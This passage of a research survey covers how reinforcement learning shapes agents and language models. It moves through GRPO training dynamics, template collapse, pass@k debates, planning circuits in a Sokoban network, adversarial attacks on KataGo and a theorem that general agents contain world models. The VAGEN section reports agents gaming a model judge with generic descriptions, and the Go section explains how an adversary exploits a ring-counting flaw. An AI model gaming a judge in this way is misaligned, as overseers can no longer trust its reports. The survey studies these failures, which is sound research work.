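Escaping a real trap requires either a temporary loss of reward or a different landscape. For the correlated bits, the simplest way to change the landscape is to train on independent bits, which removes the traps. For a tied table, the change would be to give each step its own entries, but the learner would then have to learn every step separately.

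The theorems are compatible. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that learning from long chains takes exponentially long. Rubin and Ringel show that a route without losses exists, but not that training will follow it quickly.

All of these tasks are much simpler than real reasoning. They are hard mostly because they are long, whereas a hard mathematics problem may also need a rare skill, a plan, or a search through several approaches. Huang and colleagues give their network each single step ready-made, and Ran-Milo and colleagues start theirs with a preference for the right direction. Rubin and Ringel's guarantee depends on independent inputs and separate entries for each step, but the parts of a real problem are usually correlated and a network shares its parameters across steps. Their strong entropy bonus suits a network trained from scratch, but they expect it to damage pretrained models. An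 entropy bonus didn't help the pretrained model in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

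## Language-model agents: shortcuts under reinforcement learning

Unlike a transformer that starts with no useful skills and learns group products from scratch, a pretrained language model has already learned many useful skills by imitating a huge amount of human writing. It can often solve part of a new task immediately, but it can also guess, repeat stock phrases and stop early. Reinforcement learning changes how often it does each of these.

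### The model's samples decide what it learns

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets the advantage

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes this as a basic limit of the method, along with its giving every step of an answer the same advantage, which doesn't single out the step that mattered.

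Suppose a model guesses in 99.9% of its attempts and works the problem out in the rest. About 98% of groups of 16 attempts then contain only guesses, and in those groups training reinforces whatever happened to accompany the lucky guesses. If the model worked the problem out in 20% of its attempts, only about 3% of groups would contain only guesses. Pretraining thus sets the learner's starting point on the reward landscape, and two models with different initial tendencies may learn different things from the same reward.

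### Reasoning that no longer depends on the task

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models as agents that write out reasoning before each action. Most experiments used a model with 0.5 billion parameters and three small tasks. In one, the agent chose between two slot-machine arms with names such as "Teacher" and "Engineer". The others were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole.

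The agents' performance on the slot machines and Sokoban improved early and then collapsed. At first the agents reasoned in varied ways about what the arms' names implied, but later they repeated fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues call this an "Echo Trap". The model trains on its own output, so a phrase that once accompanied a reward becomes more common and crowds out the alternatives. Rewards often became more uniform before performance fell. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at update 40 and the average reward collapsed at update 90.

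The reasoning also became shorter, falling from 307 to 90 tokens per turn over 200 updates in Sokoban. This was not always harmful, since agents trained to act without reasoning did about as well in Sokoban as those that reasoned. They did better when the experimenters changed the puzzle's vocabulary, succeeding 26.2% of the time compared with 18.8%. Reasoning did help on the slot machines. When the experimenters reversed which professions were risky, agents that reasoned scored 67.6% and those that didn't scored 56.3%.

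The main remedy was to train only on the starting situations whose rewards varied most between attempts. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the most variable 75% delayed the collapse from update 100 to update 140, and keeping only the top 50% prevented it. The full method also removed the usual penalty for departing from the original model and let updates raise probabilities faster, so its gains don't come from filtering alone.

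Researchers often watch for such collapses by measuring entropy, the variety in a model's output. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, show why this can fail. If X is the task and Z is the reasoning, the total variety splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

H(Z | X) is the variety within a single task, and I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the task. Take two equally common tasks and four stock phrases, A to D, with the model choosing evenly among the phrases it uses for each task:

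| Behaviour | Phrases for task 1 | Phrases for task 2 | Variety within a task | Dependence on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the task | A, B | C, D | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Ignores the task | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The second-row model's reasoning varies more within each task but doesn't depend on which task it faces. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. They detect it by computing how likely the model is to write each piece of reasoning given each task in the batch. If the task that produced the reasoning usually makes it most likely, the reasoning depends on the task. With 64 tasks, fully collapsed reasoning would match the right task only 1.56% of the time.

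In training runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, this measure fell before success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, the best version of the measure correlated with success at +0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. The measure is therefore a better warning sign than entropy, though still far from precise.

Wang and colleagues explain the collapse by comparing the forces on the model during an update. The task reward's effect is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards, so it vanishes when all attempts at a task earn the same reward. On such a plateau, the entropy bonus and the penalty for departing from the original model determine where the model drifts, and they push in much the same way whatever the task. The entropy bonus can also hide the problem, because it rewards varied wording whether or not that wording depends on the task.

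The proposed remedy ranks tasks by the variance of their rewards and keeps enough of the top ones to account for a set share of the total, such as 90%. With PPO, this raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake, but it made little difference on two arithmetic tasks where the model already scored above 90%. With GRPO on Frozen Lake, it lowered success by 3 points. The filter also lost its advantage when the environment became very random, because rewards then vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices.

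To test what caused the collapse, Wang and colleagues ranked Sokoban tasks by reward variance and trained four agents, each on one quarter of the ranking. The two agents trained on the more variable tasks reached 21.1% and 19.5% success, while the other two reached 10.7% and 11.0%. Dependence on the task fell steadily from the quarter with the most variance to the quarter with the least. These results support the idea that reward variance matters. But agents learn little from tasks with uniform rewards anyway, so the lower success doesn't by itself show that the other terms caused the collapse.

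### Generic descriptions that satisfy a judge

Rewarding the reasoning directly might keep it tied to the task. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a 3-billion-parameter model that chooses actions based on images. Before each action, the agent described the current state and predicted the next one. Another language model compared these statements with the true states and awarded a bonus for accuracy. The bonus and a new method for assigning credit to individual turns together raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.82 and the Sokoban score from 0.61 to 0.79.

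Some agents then learned to satisfy the judge with generic statements that did not necessarily reflect their current situation. This was most noticeable with the new credit method, which makes the agent better at obtaining any reward, including a faulty one. In Sokoban, the judge was instructed to accept imprecise and incomplete descriptions as long as the directions were right, which leaves room for vague answers. The judge can instead extract details such as positions for a fixed rule to score. Wang and colleagues report that several methods can reduce the problem.

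### Answering against a stated belief

Some shortcuts are present before reinforcement learning begins. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng et al., 2026) studied agents that gather evidence about a hidden answer, for instance by lifting cups to find an object. Before each action, the agent listed the answers it still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and the list contained several answers, three models not yet trained with reinforcement learning answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark.

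Patience earns a higher outcome reward in this task. If two cups remain, guessing earns ½ on average, while lifting one first earns almost 1 after a small discount for time. The guessing agents are therefore stuck below the best reward. But GRPO credits each step with the outcome of its whole episode, so a lucky guess reinforces guessing, and a wrong answer after a careful search discourages searching. After 50 updates, the rewards within 19% to 53% of groups were also identical, so those groups gave no training signal. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, GRPO lowered accuracy by 1.0 points and PPO by 5.1 points.

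Sin and colleagues instead used the simulator to calculate the exact probability of each answer given what the agent had seen. A teacher policy uses these probabilities to decide whether to look further or answer, and the agent's reward depends on how likely the teacher is to take the same action. With two cups left, lifting one scores about 0, while guessing scores −7.42 even if the guess is right.

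After this training, the agents answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their lists contained several answers. Accuracy rose by 17.1 points on average. The improvement carried over to simulated kitchen tasks outside their training, where one model rose from 28.4% to 61.2%. However, the method needs a training simulator that can calculate the probabilities.

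Training mostly taught the agents to act on what they could already work out, and did not make them better at interpreting evidence. On the benchmark of games like those in training, gathering more evidence raised accuracy by 26.7 points, but the agents gave slightly worse answers from the same amount of evidence, which lowered it by 8.5. Their lists of possible answers didn't become consistently more accurate either. In a separate run, rewarding only the lists gave no gain on the training games and lowered accuracy on the other two benchmarks.

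### Many attempts at one problem

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever does more than this. Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate this chance as

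1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k, as in this example with two problems:

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both are allowed many attempts at each problem. They concluded that current reinforcement learning methods mainly help a model find solutions it could already produce.

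Ganqu Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, connected this narrowing to a limit on performance. In their experiments, entropy H fell sharply early in training, and performance R followed the formula

R = −a·eᴴ + b,

with constants a and b fitted to each case. The model buys performance with entropy, and when H reaches zero, R can rise no further than b − a. The formula describes training without measures to preserve entropy, so this ceiling belongs to the training method as well as to the model. Cui and colleagues proposed clipping or penalising the updates on the small share of tokens that do most to drive entropy down, so that the model keeps more variety.

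Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined both effects in a model with 4 billion parameters. They used 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model opened its answers in 15.6 different ways per 16 attempts, and the trained model in only 3.2. They also built a hybrid that lets the base model write but uses the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differ. This happened at about 4% of tokens. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

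| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The trained model has no advantage left at 256 attempts, as expected from Yue and colleagues' work. But the hybrid keeps almost all of the trained model's gain on a single attempt and solves more problems than the trained model at 256. The trained model's own results at large k therefore understate how useful the token choices are. The hybrid's lead over the base model at 256 attempts could be due to chance, and running two models takes more compute per attempt.

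Some of the gain comes from the trained model's habit of opening with "Alright". In the main run, forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its score on a single attempt from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain. Copying other habits by rule failed. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but the base model lacked the ability to judge when to pause, and inserting "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its score to 4.5%.

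### Can training go beyond the base model?

Pass@k can't settle this question completely. A base model gives almost every string of text some probability, so it could in principle write almost any proof. If its chance of writing a particular proof is one in a million, 256 attempts will almost never produce it, and training that raises the chance to one in two in effect gives the user a new ability. Pass@k also counts right answers reached by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

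One objection to the claimed ceiling is that earlier training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer on a wide range of tasks, with measures to keep entropy from collapsing. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a harder curriculum. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the first model could solve. The first model imitated these solutions before GRPO training on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. The cycle ran three times.

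Across five models, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In total, the models trained on the curriculum solved 226 of the 538 test problems they had initially failed, but failed 38 they had previously solved. These results show that training can expand the set of problems a model can solve, but they don't show that reinforcement learning alone can do so, because the curriculum includes solutions from a teacher.

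The effect of ordinary training also varied widely around its average. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on problems from the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did, but lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on an easier set of mathematics problems from 73.6% to 55.4%. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored only 20.3% on a single attempt at the easier set, where Zhang and colleagues measured about 76% for its base version. The test settings may therefore have lowered its initial scores, and part of its gain may reflect adaptation to those settings.

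Synthetic tasks give cleaner evidence because experimenters control what the model already knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual functions for transforming strings, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of them. The model learned to apply combinations it had never seen, including longer ones than those in training. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, training on a suitable mix of easier and harder problems doubled the share of long problems that a model solved within 128 attempts. In both cases, the model built new procedures from steps it already knew.

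Together, these results suggest that the limit on what a model can learn through reinforcement learning depends on the training problems and on how much variety the model keeps, rather than being fixed by the base model's abilities. Nguyen and colleagues' gains from selecting problems and protecting old solutions are consistent with this.

### Open problems and consistent answers

By late 2026, AI systems were solving mathematics problems that had no known solution. Such results rule out the idea that language models can only reproduce solutions from their training data. They don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because a model's success also depends on its pretraining and on how much computation it uses for each answer. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems and the same amount of computation. Most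 published comparisons use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and it isn't clear that the limits of these small models apply to much larger ones.

Pass@k doesn't measure consistency, because one success in k tries is enough. A user may need a model that is right every time, even when the wording of a question changes. A model that relies on a heuristic may fail when the wording changes, but occasional random errors can also make a model look inconsistent. If a model has an independent 97% chance of being right on each try, it gets five tries in a row right only about 86% of the time. To tell the two causes apart, one would have to compare a model's errors on reworded questions with its errors on exact repeats.

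Even then, comparing finished models could not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they also differ in pretraining data and other training. Researchers could test how reinforcement learning affects consistency by giving one model the same variants before and after that stage, with the same number of tries.

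## Sokoban and Go: what strong game-playing agents have learned

A model that answers reworded questions consistently may still rely on a large collection of heuristics. Researchers have come closest to distinguishing such a collection from a global model in games, where the rules are exact, new positions are easy to generate, and some networks are small enough to examine part by part.

### Behaviour, probes and interventions

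Tests of behaviour, such as moving the cheese in the maze, require no access to the network. Researchers can also study the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from them, such as which piece stands on a chess square. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers intervene by editing the activations so that the probe's prediction changes, then check whether the agent's actions change to match.

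Probe results do not always match behaviour. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), models trained on chess games to predict a probability distribution over moves held out longer against adversaries than ordinary next-move models, in some cases nearly three times as long. But on five of the six training sets, probes recovered the board state less accurately from the models trained to predict distributions.

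### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used ordinary policy gradient methods to train a recurrent network to play the game. The network keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. It has no built-in planner or model of the rules.

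Guez and colleagues judged planning by an agent's behavior. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from limited data, and perform better with more time to think. After a billion training steps, their agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent designed to simulate look-ahead. When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5%. Making it stand still for a few steps at the start of an episode raised its success on harder levels by about 5%.

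Training on more varied levels also helped networks find a good policy. Networks trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on 900,000 did. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set acts as a natural curriculum, with easier levels leading to harder ones, while a small set makes the learner more likely to get stuck in local optima.

All of this could still come from good heuristics, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent of the same design. They guessed that the agent would predict two things about each square, which are the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible values, including "never". The network stores 32 numbers per square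 in each layer, so a linear probe for one prediction needs only 160 weights. Such probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw board, which suggests that the network had already computed the predictions and the probes only decoded them.

The predictions form connected paths from boxes to targets across the whole board. The paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes drops a path that turns out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps, its predictions became more accurate.

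To check that the agent acts on these paths, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as "never" and to point the agent or a box towards the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they also made edits of similar size using random probes:

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
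|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and made by hand. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used standard levels that a greedy player can't solve. A probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing a box's predicted direction changed the agent's action to match in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, partly because the agent tended to ignore edits that would have jammed a box against a wall. Edits to the agent's own predicted direction worked only 7% of the time, or 21% when success in any of the three directions counted, so the agent's plan on these levels mainly concerns the boxes.

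The next step was to find out how the network builds its paths. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that particular channels, each holding one number per square, stand for particular moves. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Other parts of the network then work on these values:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets start short stretches of path beside them.
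2. A second set of weights extends each stretch one square at a time in the channel's direction. These weights encode part of the game's rules, namely where a push takes a box.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extending weights carry these back along the path, which removes the last few steps and lets an alternative emerge.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

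Erasing the stored values in the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those in the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The researchers found the same kinds of extending and competing weights in four more networks trained from different random starts.

This is much stronger evidence for a global model than good scores on new levels, because it connects a plan represented in the network to the weights that build it and the actions that follow from it. The evidence comes mostly from one network design in one game. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

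### Greedy moves, pacing and larger boards

Even this agent acts greedily when it has too little time to think. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels it solved only when given six extra thinking steps. Without those steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, before its plan was long enough to show that the move would block the other boxes.

Early in some levels, the agent walks in a small circle without touching a box, despite a penalty of 0.1 points per step. This seems to be mostly a way to gain time to plan, a partial remedy the agent learned in training. Its plan tends to be poor when a circle begins, but probe accuracy then rises by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. In another version of the game, where waiting had a smaller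 penalty than moving, agents replaced many of the circling steps with waiting.

The training boards measured 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. To test larger boards, the researchers had to replace the last part of the network, which accepts only one board size. The altered agent solved 221 of 486 levels no larger than those in training, 38 of 203 larger in one dimension, and 64 of 484 larger in both. On simple but long zig-zag levels, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it waited. Some failures may come from the new part, which matched the original on only about 78% of moves in medium levels.

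The agent solved a 40-by-40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4, so its knowledge of the rules may not have been what limited it. The stronger weights kept long paths stable, although one level doesn't show how reliable the fix is.

The planner also uses a heuristic, valuing paths without counting the penalty for each step. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. Even a small network can therefore both plan and rely on heuristics.

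### Rings of stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying its last liberty, an empty point next to the group. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses those estimates to look ahead.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary makes a small living group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the ring's capture, often just one move before. More search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it:

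| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, where a visit is one step of the tree search. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that it loses to amateurs, and it wins only by producing positions that KataGo misjudges. Kellin Pelrine, a team member, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that such positions seldom arise in human games, although a straightforward strategy reliably creates them. David Wu, who developed KataGo, told Scientific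 American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### A count that goes round in circles

Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online summary of the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A natural way for it to count a group's liberties is to add each stone's liberties to the total from one neighbour and pass the sum to the next. In a line of stones, or a group that branches like a tree, this counts each liberty once. In a ring, the sum can return to its starting point and go round again, so a ring with five liberties could appear to have ten and seem safer than it is.

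Counting correctly on rings would take a more complicated procedure, and training did little to reward learning one. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a better rule could raise the win rate in ordinary self-play by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Wu's evidence comes from edited positions. Breaking the ring usually corrects KataGo's judgement, even if the group inside stays surrounded, while other changes that leave the ring intact do not. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know what rule the network had learned, and Wu agreed that the account was unproven. In the earlier comments he had put his confidence in the general idea above 70%. Wang and colleagues found suggestive evidence inside the network, where a few channels in one late layer respond very differently when a single stone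 completes the ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the role of convolution by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can connect distant points directly. The program played at the level of top humans but lost 78% of its games to an adapted adversary, so convolution alone can't be the cause. The rarity of rings in self-play remains a plausible cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equal opponent that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration and leave a program stuck.

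### How far retraining helped

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Then the researchers trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it won again. The table shows this and two other defences:

| Defence | Search per move | Win rate of an adapted adversary |
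|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 version | 4,096 visits | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer, no ring training | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The adversaries also differed across the first three rows, so those rows don't show that KataGo got worse. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbade the recapture KataGo needed.

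The most informative defence was the nine rounds of training in which the program played 18% of its games against the latest adversary, so rings were no longer rare. It learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time with moderate search. A new adversary, trained with under 5% of the defender's computation, still won 81% of games at 512 visits, again with a ring. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training had made attacks harder.

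To a human player, the rings look much alike, and the correct defence is about equally easy against each. The program seems to have learned defences that work for particular sizes and shapes. This may be because a narrow defence already wins nearly every game against the current adversary, so there is little reward for learning a general one. Training that adds situations where a heuristic fails may therefore produce another heuristic if those situations are too similar. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more kinds of attack, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

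### What competence at many goals implies

The Sokoban researchers looked for parts of a model and found them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that some agents must have a world model. They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed rules, at least two actions, and a route from every state to every other. The agent sees the full state and accepts goals as instructions, including sequences of up to n subgoals and choices between such sequences. For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

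The proof extracts the agent's model from its choices between alternatives. Suppose a step on ice has an unknown probability of slipping, and the agent's goal is to take the step 100 times and slip either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action commits it to one alternative, and a competent agent picks the likelier one. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards, the probability of slipping is about 30%.

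An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong number, so the estimate has an error. Writing P for the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, this gives:

| Subgoals n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode fairly accurate probabilities if it can pursue long enough goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself, so the agent may be wrong about whether the outcome ever happens.

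Real agents rarely meet a standard that covers every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested. The average error of the extracted model was still low and shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This result is encouraging, but the experiment used only one type of environment, which was small and randomly generated.

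A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals they must reach with their next action. The behaviour of such an agent may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it is optimal. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to light a lamp. An agent that always presses the left one does as well as possible whether the chance is 1% or 99%, so it doesn't need to know which. With longer goals, it might have to choose between relying on the lamp lighting ten times and taking another route, and the better choice depends on the chance.

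Such an agent is myopic in its goals, like one with a discount factor of zero, though not necessarily in the cues it uses. The first theorem doesn't apply directly to KataGo or the Sokoban agents, because they don't accept arbitrary goals as instructions.

### What counts as having a model

KataGo's tree search uses the exact rules of Go, so it has a perfect world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. It loses because it can't search to the end of the game and must rely on its network's evaluations of the positions it reaches. The theorem shows that competence requires a world model, not that having one is enough for competence. A global model, in the sense used for the gridworlds and mazes, must also lead to the right actions. KataGo's combination of exact rules and learned evaluations doesn't do this for rings of stones.

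Another objection is that the theorem's standard for a model is too low. It would apply to an enormous table that listed a suitable action for every goal and every history. The transition probabilities could be calculated from that table, though no part of it would look like a model or do any planning. The theorem therefore can't distinguish a global model from a large enough set of heuristics, but it shows that such a set would have to contain as much information as the model. Richens and colleagues accept that their result doesn't show whether an agent uses the model to plan. They also leave open what an agent must learn when it can't see the whole state.

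To count an edited activation as part of a world model, researchers expect the agent to respond as if the world had changed in the same way. Richens and colleagues argue that expecting such sensible responses already assumes a causal model, so using interventions as evidence risks being circular. The objection has less force when the response is a measured result that could have turned out otherwise. On the hard Sokoban levels, for example, edits to a box's direction often changed what the agent did, while edits to the agent's own direction seldom had any effect.
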